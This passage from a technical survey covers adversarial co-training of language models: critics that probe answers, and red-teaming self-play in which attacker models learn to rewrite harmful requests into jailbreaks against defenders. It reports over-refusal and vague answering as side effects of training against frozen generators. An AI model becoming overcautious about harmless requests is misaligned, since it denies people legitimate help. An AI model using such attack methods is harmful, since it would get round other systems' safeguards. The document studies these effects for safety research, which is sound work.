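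In the programming task, the critic writes an input on which it expects the program to fail. The grader runs the program and a reference solution on that input and compares the results. The average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct across several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6 after training on 2,000 problems with 192,000 test runs. A method that runs a fixed set of tests reached 55.9 with about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million test runs. The critic's main advantage in both tasks is that it needs far fewer checks.

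Freezing the critic gave a surprising result on biographies. These are the averages for eight-sentence biographies by the smaller Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
| Trained critic, random grades | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

The frozen critic did slightly better on the main measure, precision, which is the share of a text's claims that are true. Precision ignores what the text leaves out, so a biography with a single true claim would score 1. The instruction fixed the number of sentences but not how much detail each had to contain, so the answerer could raise its score by being vague.

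Compared with the frozen critic, the trained critic led to 3.8 more correct claims per biography and 1.1 more false ones. About 78% of the extra claims were true, which is below the average for either version, so including them lowers precision even though the reader learns more. *RLAC* concludes that the frozen critic inflates precision without improving accuracy. That goes a little too far, because the frozen critic's biographies also contained the fewest false claims. The trained critic's biographies are better for uses where a false claim does less harm than about three and a half correct claims do good.

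The evidence that the frozen critic became less effective at finding the answerer's errors is clearer. Late in training, about 81% of the claims it flagged were correct, against about 60% for the trained critic after 16 rounds. In the programming task, the share of its tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The fall is unlikely to mean only that the programs had fewer bugs, because the answerer paired with the trained critic improved more, yet that critic still found bugs at a higher rate. The frozen critic's tests had become small variations on earlier ones, and the answerer could pass them by simplifying its programs.

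The effect on the finished programs was small. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, the success rate rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the trained one. That is one more problem solved in the first case and three in the second.

A frozen generator can still adapt its probes to the answerer, because it reads each new answer. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*. In their method, a frozen copy of the starting model compares the answerer's candidate answers in pairs. It writes tests for evidence that would favour one answer over the other, checks them against the source material, and rewards the answer with the most net support. On PrefEval, which tests whether a chatbot respects preferences a user has stated, accuracy was 77.8% when the frozen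 model wrote new tests for the current answers. With tests fixed at the start, it was 46.6%, barely above the untrained model's 44.7%. The gap was much smaller (71.7 against 69.4) on a task with a few fixed labels, where answers can vary less. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the PrefEval gap is large enough to suggest that some of the benefit people attribute to training the generator comes from letting it see current answers.

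Ong and colleagues also ran RLAC on four tasks without ground-truth labels for the rewards. It improved on the untrained model in three of them and did slightly worse in the fourth, detecting humour. Its average rank matched that of a method with fixed grading criteria. A trained critic's flexibility therefore seems to help little without a reliable grader. The random-grades row in the table supports this, since accuracy there ended below its starting value.

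### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

In red-teaming, the attacker writes its probe before the defender answers, so a frozen attacker cannot adjust its probes to what the defender has learned. Self-RedTeam trains the attacker alongside the defender by using one model for both roles. Half of its 26,000 training requests are harmful and half are benign. The model first receives an attacker's instruction and rewrites half of the harmful requests and half of the benign ones. It then receives the defender's instruction and replies to all the requests, both rewritten and unchanged. Its private reasoning in each role is hidden from the other. A classifier labels each request and reply, and a single update to the shared weights uses the results from both roles.

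Liu and colleagues support this design with their theorem that a defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every prompt. An unsafe reply earns the defender −1 and a refusal earns 0. Suppose the defender replied unsafely to some prompt at equilibrium. The attacker could send only that prompt, which would give the defender −1. Since the attacker can't gain by switching strategies at equilibrium, the defender's payoff must already be −1. But the defender could then get 0 by refusing every prompt, so this can't be an equilibrium.

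The theorem requires a refusal never to earn a negative reward, the attacker to be free to send any prompt, and the reward model to recognise every unsafe reply. It also requires each player to be able to change while the other stays the same, which is hard to guarantee when both share weights. Liu and colleagues note that it describes an equilibrium and does not promise that training will reach one. (Nor does it rule out the defender that always refuses.)

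To reconcile the theorem with the extra rewards used in training, their latest version treats these rewards as rules that limit each player's strategies, including a rule that the defender must not refuse benign requests. It says that the theorem then applies unchanged, but the proof needs a small repair because it relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the new rule forbids. A defender that refuses harmful requests and safely answers benign ones would work instead, provided the reward model scores it that way.

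Training one model on opposite rewards is noisier if both roles share a baseline. Suppose each game is worth +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and the defender wins 90% of the time. The defender's mean reward is 0.8 and the attacker's is −0.8. A baseline averaged over both roles would be 0, so training would lower the probability of nearly every attack in the batch and raise that of nearly every reply. These effects cancel on average over many samples, but they add noise. Self-RedTeam instead normalises rewards within each role, using the role's mean and standard deviation as GRPO uses a group's. Ignoring the KL penalty, the standard deviation in the example is 0.6 for both roles. A successful attack then gets an advantage of +3 and a failed one −0.33, while a safe reply gets +0.33 and an unsafe one −3. Liu and colleagues found normalising by role critical for training a single model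 on opposing rewards.

The latest results cover five models. The share of successful attacks on WildJailbreak fell from 86.4% to 48.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 74.2% to 37.2% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 67.5% to 21.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Compliance with harmless XSTest prompts rose slightly for all three sizes of Qwen. La Malfa and colleagues found the small falls mentioned earlier when they tested Self-RedTeam models of the same sizes, so the direction of the effect on Qwen is uncertain.

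Self-RedTeam also trains on ordinary conversations that the original model wrote. Without them, the 14B model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general usefulness, fell from 36.9 to 21.0. It fell almost as far, to 22.5, when the defender trained alone, so joint training with an attacker probably didn't cause the drop.

Training with an attacker made the defender safer, though the gain varied by benchmark. With the ordinary conversations included, a 14B defender trained through self-play failed on 37.2% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 50.5% for one trained without an attacker. On HarmBench the rates were 6.4% and 8.4%, and on "Do Anything Now" prompts they were almost the same. The defender that trained alone appears to have seen only requests that no attacker had rewritten, so the comparison shows the value of having an attacker but not whether the attacker needed to keep learning.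 Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training the defender alone and used no extra GPU memory.

### Do shared weights weaken the attacker?

La Malfa and colleagues argue that one model cannot be a proper opponent for itself. Let $\theta$ be the shared weights, $y_A$ the attacker's prompt, $y_D$ the defender's reply and $r$ the defender's reward. Each role has a direction in which it would like to move the weights:

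$$g_D=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)\big],\qquad g_A=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\big].$$

Moving along $g_D$ improves the replies to the current prompts, and moving along $g_A$ improves the prompts against the current replies. La Malfa and colleagues use a first-order expansion to show that a small defender step, $\theta^+=\theta+\eta g_D$ with learning rate $\eta$, changes the attacker's objective by $\eta\langle g_A,g_D\rangle$. The inner product of the two gradients is positive if their directions partly agree and negative if they conflict. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that training collapses to "self-consistency", in which the attacks no longer put pressure on the defender.

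The expansion leaves out a term. The attacker's objective $J_A$ also falls because the defender now replies better, which would happen with separate weights too. The full first-order change is

$$J_A(\theta^+)-J_A(\theta)\;\approx\;\eta\big(\langle g_A,g_D\rangle-\|g_D\|^2\big).$$

The inner product arises from sharing weights, so the effect raised in the objection is real. But the derivation does not require the inner product to be negative, and La Malfa and colleagues do not report measuring it. It could be positive, for example if a better understanding of what counts as harmful helps in both roles.

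Self-RedTeam also doesn't take separate defender steps. It updates both roles together, so a simplified version of its step moves the weights by $\eta(g_A+g_D)$. Write $k$ for the inner product. Leaving out the factor $\eta$, the attacks improve by $\|g_A\|^2+k$ and the replies by $\|g_D\|^2+k$. The defender's score in the game changes by the difference between the two, which is

$$\|g_D\|^2-\|g_A\|^2.$$

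The $k$ cancels, so separate weights would give the same change. Suppose both squared lengths are 1 and $k=-0.5$. Each role then improves by 0.5 instead of the 1 it would with separate weights, but the score between them doesn't change in either case.

This calculation assumes plain gradient steps, equal learning rates and exactly opposite rewards, none of which holds perfectly in practice. Still, it suggests a weaker and more plausible form of the objection, which is that sharing weights may hold back both roles in a way that doesn't show up in their games against each other. Detecting it would take tests against outside opponents.

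Another argument for collapse is that training one model in both roles pulls it in opposing directions. After a failed attack, the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely, while after a successful one it makes the attack more likely and the unsafe reply less likely. La Malfa and colleagues describe these as colliding forces that leave the model in a "stagnant middle ground". But a separate attacker would also learn to drop failed attacks and repeat successful ones. And because the two roles have different instructions, one network can learn to attack under one and refuse under the other.

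Self-RedTeam's results do not look like a collapse either. The defender improved against attacks from outside the game, and the attacker's tactics stayed varied. Under self-play, no tactic appeared in more than 30% of attacks, whereas an attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. Separate weights might still have produced a stronger attacker.

### Separate adapters on a frozen base

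As a remedy, La Malfa and colleagues propose freezing the original model and training two small adapters, one for each role. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two much thinner matrices whose product is added to it. Since the attacker and defender have separate adapters, a training step for one doesn't change the other's weights. The largest pair of adapters adds about 250 million parameters to the 14B model, or 2% of its size, and trains in five hours on three GPUs.

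La Malfa and colleagues compared the attackers by giving each one 100 harmful requests to rewrite and having GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Against the original Qwen models, the adapter attackers succeeded 35% of the time at 3B and 24% at 7B, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. In cross-play, where each method's attacker faces the other method's defender, the adapter attackers succeeded 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, compared with 6% at both sizes for Self-RedTeam's.

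The cross-play figures are not enough to support La Malfa and colleagues' conclusion that the shared-weight defender is much more permissive, because the two defenders faced different attackers. At 7B, the adapter attacker was 2.7 times as successful as Self-RedTeam's attacker against the original model, so a stronger attacker could explain most of the threefold difference in cross-play.

The attacker results are more convincing, but factors other than weight sharing could also explain them. At 3B, Self-RedTeam's attacker often produced comments about how to improve a prompt instead of writing a usable one. Its average on reasoning benchmarks also dropped from 74.5% to 67.1%, while the adapter version kept 73.8%. Training all the weights may have damaged the small model, and freezing the base would prevent that even if both roles shared one adapter. The experiments don't include a single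 shared adapter with the same settings, which would have been a cleaner comparison.

Stronger attackers also did not reliably produce safer defenders. At 3B, the adapter defender was clearly better than Self-RedTeam's, with WildJailbreak attacks succeeding 72.1% of the time rather than 88.5%. Results were mixed at 7B, and at 14B Self-RedTeam's defender did better on most of the harmful-request tests.

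Using a separate generator does not guarantee stability. One 7B run, which used larger adapters, was working normally after 50 steps, but by step 100 its compliance with harmless XSTest prompts had fallen from 90.4% to 3.2%. Models that collapse this way typically repeat exclamation marks.

### Two complete models

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker and defender as two full models that share no weights. They alternate, with the defender training for 15 steps against a fixed attacker and then the attacker training for 15 steps against a fixed defender. The untrained model often declined to write attacks, so the attacker first learns from worked examples.

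The three red-teaming systems differ in much more than how they share weights:

| | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What trains | One full model | Two adapters, frozen base | Two full models |
| GPUs | 4 | 3 | 4 per role |
| Learning rate | 5×10⁻⁷, falling to 5×10⁻⁸ | Attacker 1×10⁻⁶, defender 3×10⁻⁶ | 1×10⁻⁶ |
| Attacker's preparation | None | None | Worked examples |
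| Grader in training | Mainly WildGuard | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard |

MAGIC, by Wen and colleagues, has a stronger safety theorem than Self-RedTeam. If the defender samples its replies, Self-RedTeam's theorem ensures only that the average reward for each prompt is not negative, so the defender could still occasionally give an unsafe reply. MAGIC's theorem uses a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Every reply the defender might give then earns the highest reward available for that prompt. Since a safe refusal is always available, that reward cannot be negative, so no reply is unsafe.

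The improvement is smaller than it sounds. At any Nash equilibrium, the defender responds optimally to the prompts the attacker sends, so the two theorems differ only on prompts the attacker doesn't send. MAGIC's theorem assumes that the defender responds optimally to those too, which makes its replies safe. Training gives the defender no direct practice on prompts that never occur.

In the experiments, MAGIC's defender was much safer than Self-RedTeam's. On Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time, against 44.2% for Self-RedTeam and 70.1% for the original model. Qwen3Guard graded both this test and MAGIC's training, which may have inflated MAGIC's result. MAGIC's lead was smaller when GPT-4o judged a separate set of attacks on HarmBench requests, where the most effective method succeeded 54.7% of the time against MAGIC and 66.9% against Self-RedTeam. The 14B MAGIC defender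 also became noticeably less useful. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 38.1 to 31.0, while Self-RedTeam's rose to 42.5.

MAGIC's attacker also became stronger against other models. With one attempt per request, it succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-7B 58.0% of the time, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker, and it also did better against Llama, Mistral and Gemini models. It had no such advantage against MAGIC's own defender, because that defender had adapted so closely to it during training. Its success rate there was 9.0%, slightly below the untrained attacker's 10.5%.

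Wen and colleagues also ran the test that Self-RedTeam lacked, in which the attacker keeps rewriting requests but its weights stay frozen. All figures are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B:

| | Original | Frozen attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 70.1 | 12.7 | 19.8 |
| Compliance, harmless WildJailbreak prompts | 99.2 | 91.6 | 96.8 |
| Compliance, harmless XSTest prompts | 94.0 | 81.2 | 94.5 |
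| AlpacaEval 2 (general usefulness) | 33.7 | 23.5 | 33.2 |

Training against the frozen attacker produced the defender that was harder to break, but that defender also refused nearly one in five harmless XSTest prompts. The biography results were similar, in that the answerer trained against the frozen critic made fewer false claims but also fewer true ones. In both cases, the answerer trained against a frozen generator became more cautious, so it looked better on a measure that counted only mistakes.

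Training the attacker in MAGIC may have helped because the attacker earns a reward when the defender refuses a harmless request, so it can learn to exploit a defender that refuses too readily. When the attacker is frozen, the only check on excessive refusal is the defender's own penalty for it.

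## Choosing the update rule: why the two models circle and what convergence theorems promise

When both models learn, developers have to choose how to coordinate their updates. Self-RedTeam updates both roles in a single step, while MAGIC trains one model for a while and then the other. Even in a game small enough to solve by hand, with each model following the correct gradient, this choice determines whether the models approach their equilibrium, circle it or move away from it.

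### A game with two topics

Take again the answerer that has time to check only the dates or only the job titles in a biography, and the generator that attacks one or the other. Let $x$ be the probability that the answerer checks the job titles, minus ½, and let $y$ be the probability that the generator attacks the dates, minus ½. An attack succeeds when it hits the detail that the answerer left unchecked, so the success rate of probes is

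$$(\tfrac12+x)(\tfrac12+y)+(\tfrac12-x)(\tfrac12-y)=\tfrac12+2xy.$$

Training pushes the answerer to lower this rate and the generator to raise it. If we drop the constant and absorb the factor 2 into the step size, the objective becomes $f(x,y)=xy$, which the answerer minimises over $x$ and the generator maximises over $y$. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where each model chooses each of its two options with probability 1/2.

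The slope of $f$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction, so each model's update depends only on the other model's position. While the generator favours dates, the answerer shifts towards checking dates. That leaves the job titles less checked, so the generator shifts towards them. The answerer follows, which leaves the dates less checked again. Neither model slows down as it passes through its own balanced point, because the other model is then furthest from balance.

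### Simultaneous and alternating steps

With step size $\eta$, simultaneous gradient descent-ascent computes both updates from the old positions:

$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x.$$

After squaring and adding, the cross terms $-2\eta xy$ and $+2\eta xy$ cancel, which leaves

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

At $\eta=0.1$, every step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01, so 100 steps multiply the distance itself by about 1.64. In the real game, the growth stops when one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't prevent the circling. One full circle takes about $2\pi/\eta$ steps and widens the path by a factor of about $e^{\pi\eta}$, which is 1.37 at $\eta=0.1$ and 1.03 at $\eta=0.01$.

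If the models take turns, the generator responds to the answerer's new position, so $y'=y+\eta x'$. The quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ then never changes. To see this, substitute $y'-\eta x'=y$ and then $x'+\eta y=x$:

$$x'^2+y'(y'-\eta x')=x'^2+y'y=x'(x'+\eta y)+y^2=x'x+y^2=x^2+y^2-\eta xy.$$

For $\eta<2$, the points with the same value of this quantity form an ellipse, and the models stay on it. At $\eta=0.1$ the ellipse is nearly a circle, and the distance from the equilibrium varies by only about 5%. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves the same behaviour for bilinear games of any size, meaning games whose payoff is linear in each side's strategy when the other side's is fixed.

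While one model waits, the other's slope stays constant, so $k$ steps in a row add up to one step of size $k\eta$. In this game, MAGIC's turns of 15 steps at $\eta=0.1$ would amount to steps of size 1.5. The path would stay bounded, but the distance from the equilibrium could vary by a factor of up to 2.6. If $k\eta$ exceeded 2, the models would move away from the equilibrium.

The training curve hardly shows the circling. If the models circle at a distance of 0.1, the success rate of probes stays between 49% and 51%. But at one point on the circle, the answerer checks the dates only 40% of the time, and a generator that attacked only dates would succeed 60% of the time.

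### Looking ahead

In both rules, each model reacts to a position that the other is about to leave. Extragradient steps correct for this, and *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) traces them to a 1976 paper by Korpelevich. Both models take a trial step, compute the gradients there, return to where they started and move along the new gradients:

$$\hat x=x-\eta y,\quad \hat y=y+\eta x,\qquad x'=x-\eta\hat y=(1-\eta^2)x-\eta y,\quad y'=y+\eta\hat x=(1-\eta^2)y+\eta x.$$

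The cross terms cancel again, and

$$x'^2+y'^2=\big[(1-\eta^2)^2+\eta^2\big](x^2+y^2)=(1-\eta^2+\eta^4)(x^2+y^2).$$

At $\eta=0.1$ the factor is 0.9901, and 100 steps shrink the distance to about 0.61 of its starting value. But each step needs two gradients, which in reinforcement learning means sampling and grading two batches of text. With the same number of batches as 100 ordinary steps, the distance shrinks only to 0.78 of its starting value.

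Each optimistic gradient step needs only one new batch. It estimates the next gradient from the last change, using $2g_t-g_{t-1}$ in place of the current gradient $g_t$. In the two-topic game, 100 of these steps shrink the distance to about 0.60.

*A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (2019) explains that both methods work because they approximate the proximal point method, in which each model responds to the other's position *after* the update. In this game, that means solving $x'=x-\eta y'$ and $y'=y+\eta x'$ together, which divides the squared distance by $1+\eta^2$ instead of multiplying by it. The extragradient factor, $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, is the start of the series for $1/(1+\eta^2)$.

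Reacting to old information has the opposite effect. If each model responds to the other's position one step earlier, the distance grows about fourfold in 100 steps. AdvGame samples from running averages of model weights, which also lag behind the current models, so its method would widen the circles in this game. Yet AdvGame did much better with the averages than without them. Perhaps circling wasn't its main problem, or the averages smoothed out enough noise to make up for the delay.

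Noise also weakens the case for looking ahead. Suppose every gradient carries independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. An extragradient step removes a fraction of about $\eta^2$ of the squared distance, while the noise adds about $2\eta^2\sigma^2$. Both amounts scale with $\eta^2$, so the squared distance levels off near $2\sigma^2$, however small the step size. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) point out that with noisy gradients these methods need additional measures, such as variance reduction or special step-size schedules.

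### Adding a penalty

Another way to stop the circling is to penalise both models for moving away from a fixed point. With a quadratic penalty of strength $\lambda$ on each side, the objective becomes

$$f(x,y)=xy+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}x^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}y^2,$$

and the simultaneous updates become

$$x'=(1-\eta\lambda)x-\eta y,\qquad y'=(1-\eta\lambda)y+\eta x.$$

Each step multiplies the squared distance by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\eta^2$. This is less than 1 if $\eta^2\lambda^2+\eta^2<2\eta\lambda$, and dividing by $\eta$ gives the condition

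$$\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)>\eta.$$

At $\eta=0.1$, any $\lambda$ from just over 0.05 to just under 20 satisfies the condition. With $\lambda=0.2$, 100 steps shrink the distance to 0.22, using one gradient per step. If only one model has the penalty, training with a small step converges when $\lambda>\eta$, so the minimum penalty is about twice as large as when both models have it.

The penalty also reduces the effect of noise. Each step removes a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$ of the squared distance, while the noise still adds about $2\eta^2\sigma^2$, so the squared distance levels off near $\eta\sigma^2/\lambda$. A smaller step size does lower this level.

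The KL penalty has much the same effect. When the choice between two topics is nearly even, its KL divergence from a fair coin is about $2x^2$, so a KL coefficient of $\beta$ corresponds to $\lambda=2\beta$ in this game.

The drawback is that a penalty usually moves the equilibrium. The example avoids this only because its penalty pulls towards $x=y=0$, which is already the equilibrium. If the penalty pulls towards a reference point at distance $D$ instead, setting both slopes to zero gives a new equilibrium at distance

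$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}\,D$$

from the original one. That is about $0.2D$ for $\lambda=0.2$ and $0.71D$ for $\lambda=1$. Developers can reduce this bias by letting the models settle and then making the settled models the new reference. Each such round multiplies the remaining distance by the same factor, so with $\lambda=0.2$ two rounds leave about 4% of it.

In larger zero-sum games, a KL penalty also determines which equilibrium the models can reach. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other, so the game has exactly one equilibrium. In this quantal response equilibrium, each side plays its reference policy, reweighted to favour actions with higher payoffs against the other side's equilibrium policy.

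KL penalties on both models can help with the refusal problem. The earlier game without a fixed share of benign requests had many equilibria, some of them useless. With the penalties, the odds that the answerer takes care at equilibrium are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{q/\beta}$, where $q$ is the share of benign requests. Since $q$ cannot be negative, the answerer is at least as careful as the reference model. But if the reference model refuses nearly everything and $q$ is small, the penalties do little to change that.

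### Average and last-iterate convergence

Many classical results on zero-sum games concern the average of all the strategies that the players have used, because the average can converge while the players keep circling. In the two-topic game, each answerer step changes $x$ by $-\eta y$. Adding up $T$ steps and rearranging gives the generator's average position:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}y_t=\frac{x_0-x_T}{\eta T}.$$

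With alternating steps, $x$ stays bounded, so the average shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. If the models circle at a distance of 0.1 with $\eta=0.1$, the generator's average over 1,000 steps is within about 0.002 of the equilibrium, even though the models themselves are no closer than when they started. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) also establishes a $1/T$ rate for alternating updates.

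To use a language model's average strategy, a developer would have to save every version and choose one at random for each question. Averaging the versions' weights produces a model that behaves differently. Suppose one version checks the dates 99% of the time and another does so 50% of the time. Choosing between them at random means the dates are checked 74.5% of the time. But if a single weight sets the log-odds of checking the dates, averaging that weight gives 91%.

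Averaging weights can give a worse result in a network with several layers. A toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another computes the same function with weights $(1,1)$ as with $(-1,-1)$, but the average of those weights, $(0,0)$, outputs zero for every input. Averaging weights often works in practice when the versions are similar, but the theorems about average strategies don't cover it.

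*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantee for self-play fine-tuning applies to the average of the models, whereas practitioners evaluate the last one. A last-iterate guarantee would show that the strategies in use at step $t$ approach the equilibrium as $t$ grows. Researchers usually measure progress by the duality gap, the total that the two sides could gain if each switched to a best response. The gap is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In the two-topic game it is $|x|+|y|$, measured in the success rate of probes.

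Last-iterate convergence is harder when the players learn from samples. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) consider players who see the payoffs of their own sampled actions but not what the opponent did. They prove that no method can guarantee that the last iterate's root-mean-square gap shrinks faster than $T^{-1/4}$, whereas averages achieve $T^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take 100 million rounds for the last iterate and 10,000 for the average. In the two-topic game, the difficulty arises because checking the dates and checking the job titles become equally good as the generator approaches an even split, so the answerer receives less and less information about where its own balance lies.

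In co-training, developers can record both the probe and the answer, which removes this obstacle. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, gives an algorithm for this case whose gap shrinks like $\sqrt{d/t}$, where $d$ is the number of actions available to each player. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

This is a strong result for small games, but it offers little practical assurance for language models. Zhang chose the algorithm's constants to make the proof work, and they are very large. In a two-action game at 90% confidence, the first phase takes more than 3.8 million rounds and guarantees only that the gap falls from 2, the largest possible value, to 1. For a language model, every possible text is a separate action. Even 20-word texts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would give $10^{80}$ actions.

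### Theorems for language-model preference games

The theorems closest to language-model training concern Nash learning from human feedback, a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the payoff is the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. Preferences can be circular, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which a single score per answer could not represent. The game is symmetric, so one model can play both sides. An answerer and a probe generator have different jobs, so these theorems apply to co-training only by analogy.

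*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) applies extragradient steps to this game with a KL penalty. With exact gradients, its bound on the policy's KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium is multiplied by $1-\eta\beta$ at each step. Gradient noise adds a fixed error to the bound but doesn't slow convergence. The theorem requires a step size $\eta$ of at most $1/(\beta+2n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of possible answers. At the largest allowed step size, with $\beta=0.1$, the bound takes about 1,400 steps to halve for 100 possible answers and about 14 million for a million answers.

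Zhou and colleagues also trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their best EGPO checkpoint beat the reference model 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the best checkpoint from any other method. In direct comparisons with MPO, another method with a last-iterate guarantee, EGPO won only 50.6% to 53.1% of the time. The model that supplied the preferences during training also judged these tests.

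The experiment did not test last-iterate convergence, because Zhou and colleagues selected the two checkpoints with the highest win rates for each method, and EGPO's came from epochs 5 and 8 of 10. The theory requires sampling pairs of answers uniformly from all possible answers, but most of those would be meaningless text, so the team sampled from the current model at a high temperature instead.

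A KL penalty biases the solution somewhat away from the original equilibrium. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoid the penalty in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* by using optimistic multiplicative weights. This method scales each answer's probability exponentially with its payoff and, like optimistic gradient steps, uses a prediction of the next payoff. After an initial period, the policy approaches the original equilibrium at a linear rate, with the error shrinking by a roughly constant factor per step. In simulations with 10 actions, methods with a penalty stopped improving at a gap that depended on $\beta$, while this one kept converging.

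The theorem requires an equilibrium in which every possible answer has a positive probability. Language models don't meet this condition if their answers include gibberish that always does worse than some sensible reply, since no equilibrium would use it. Even when the condition holds, the speed of convergence depends on the game. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that last-iterate convergence can be arbitrarily slow for a broad class of methods that includes theirs, even with two actions. They tested neural policies on games with 100 actions but did not have the resources to fine-tune a language model.

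Adding a third player removes most of these guarantees. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that two-player alignment games have algorithms with last-iterate guarantees, but that no general convergence result covers the corresponding self-play methods with more players. This matters for Kirchner and colleagues' game, which has two provers and a verifier.

### When the objective is not bilinear

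The co-training objective is bilinear if each model can adjust the probability of every output separately. It stops being bilinear once the models are neural networks, because changing one weight changes many probabilities at once. This could in principle help the models converge, but it doesn't reliably.

Researchers encountered the problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator trains against a discriminator that learns to tell its output from real images. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces a GAN to one parameter per model. All the real data lie at 0, the generator places all its output at $\theta$, and the discriminator gives a point $z$ the score $\psi z$. The objective is $h(\psi\theta)$ plus a constant, where $h$ is a smooth function whose slope is never zero.

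Near the equilibrium $\theta=\psi=0$, this objective behaves like the product $\psi\theta$. If training follows the gradients continuously, $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant, whatever the curvature of $h$. Simultaneous steps move away from the equilibrium at every learning rate, and alternating steps circled it in Mescheder and colleagues' simulation. Penalising the discriminator's slope or adding noise to the data restores convergence near the equilibrium. The slope penalty acts much like the one-sided penalty in the two-topic game. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) shows that a newer loss has the same gradients in this example and that training with it also circles without regularisation.

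For smooth objectives in general, even finding a local equilibrium can be hard. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) considers points where neither side can gain more than $\epsilon$ by moving at most $\delta$. Such a point always exists if $\delta$ is small enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete when constraints link the two sides' choices. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general algorithm.

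Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that methods that can only evaluate the objective and its gradient need, in the worst case, a number of evaluations that is exponential in the number of parameters. Ordinary minimisation is much easier, since gradient descent can find an approximate local minimum with a number of evaluations proportional to $1/\epsilon$.

*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves that the problem can be PPAD-hard even for a bilinear objective if the two sides have different linked constraints. This left open whether the constraints caused the difficulty, which would make the result less relevant to separate neural networks. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, settled the question by proving that the problem remains PPAD-hard when every parameter can range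 freely between 0 and 1. They connect the difficulty to the lack of a measure of progress. Gradient descent with suitable steps keeps lowering its objective, so it can't return to an earlier point, but gradient descent-ascent has no quantity that steadily improves in this way and can cycle.

These are worst-case results. Unless PPAD turns out to be easy, no fast method works for every smooth objective, but the objectives in language-model training may not be among the hard ones.

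Training can also converge to a cycle that contains no solution. Hsieh and colleagues demonstrate this by adding a small term to the two-topic objective:

$$f(x,y)=xy+\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4\right).$$

The extra term changes the squared distance from the origin at a rate proportional to $y^2-y^4$. Averaged around a circle of radius $r$, $y^2$ is $r^2/2$ and $y^4$ is $3r^4/8$. On average, the term therefore pushes the models outwards when $r^2<\tfrac43$ and inwards when $r^2>\tfrac43$, so they end up circling at a radius of about 1.15.

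Extragradient steps don't solve this problem when the step size shrinks over time. Their inward pull is proportional to $\eta^2$, while the outward push from the extra term is proportional to $\eta\varepsilon$, so the push is stronger once $\eta$ is small enough. In a second example by Hsieh and colleagues, a stable solution exists, but an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels runs that start outside. Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts its step sizes, failed on both examples. Averaging the positions made training stop at a point that was not a solution. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large networks.

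Even when gradient descent-ascent converges, it may reach a point that is not an equilibrium if both models learn at the same speed. Fiez and Ratliff (2020) address this problem in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* by having the models learn at different speeds.

### Where language-model training departs from the theory

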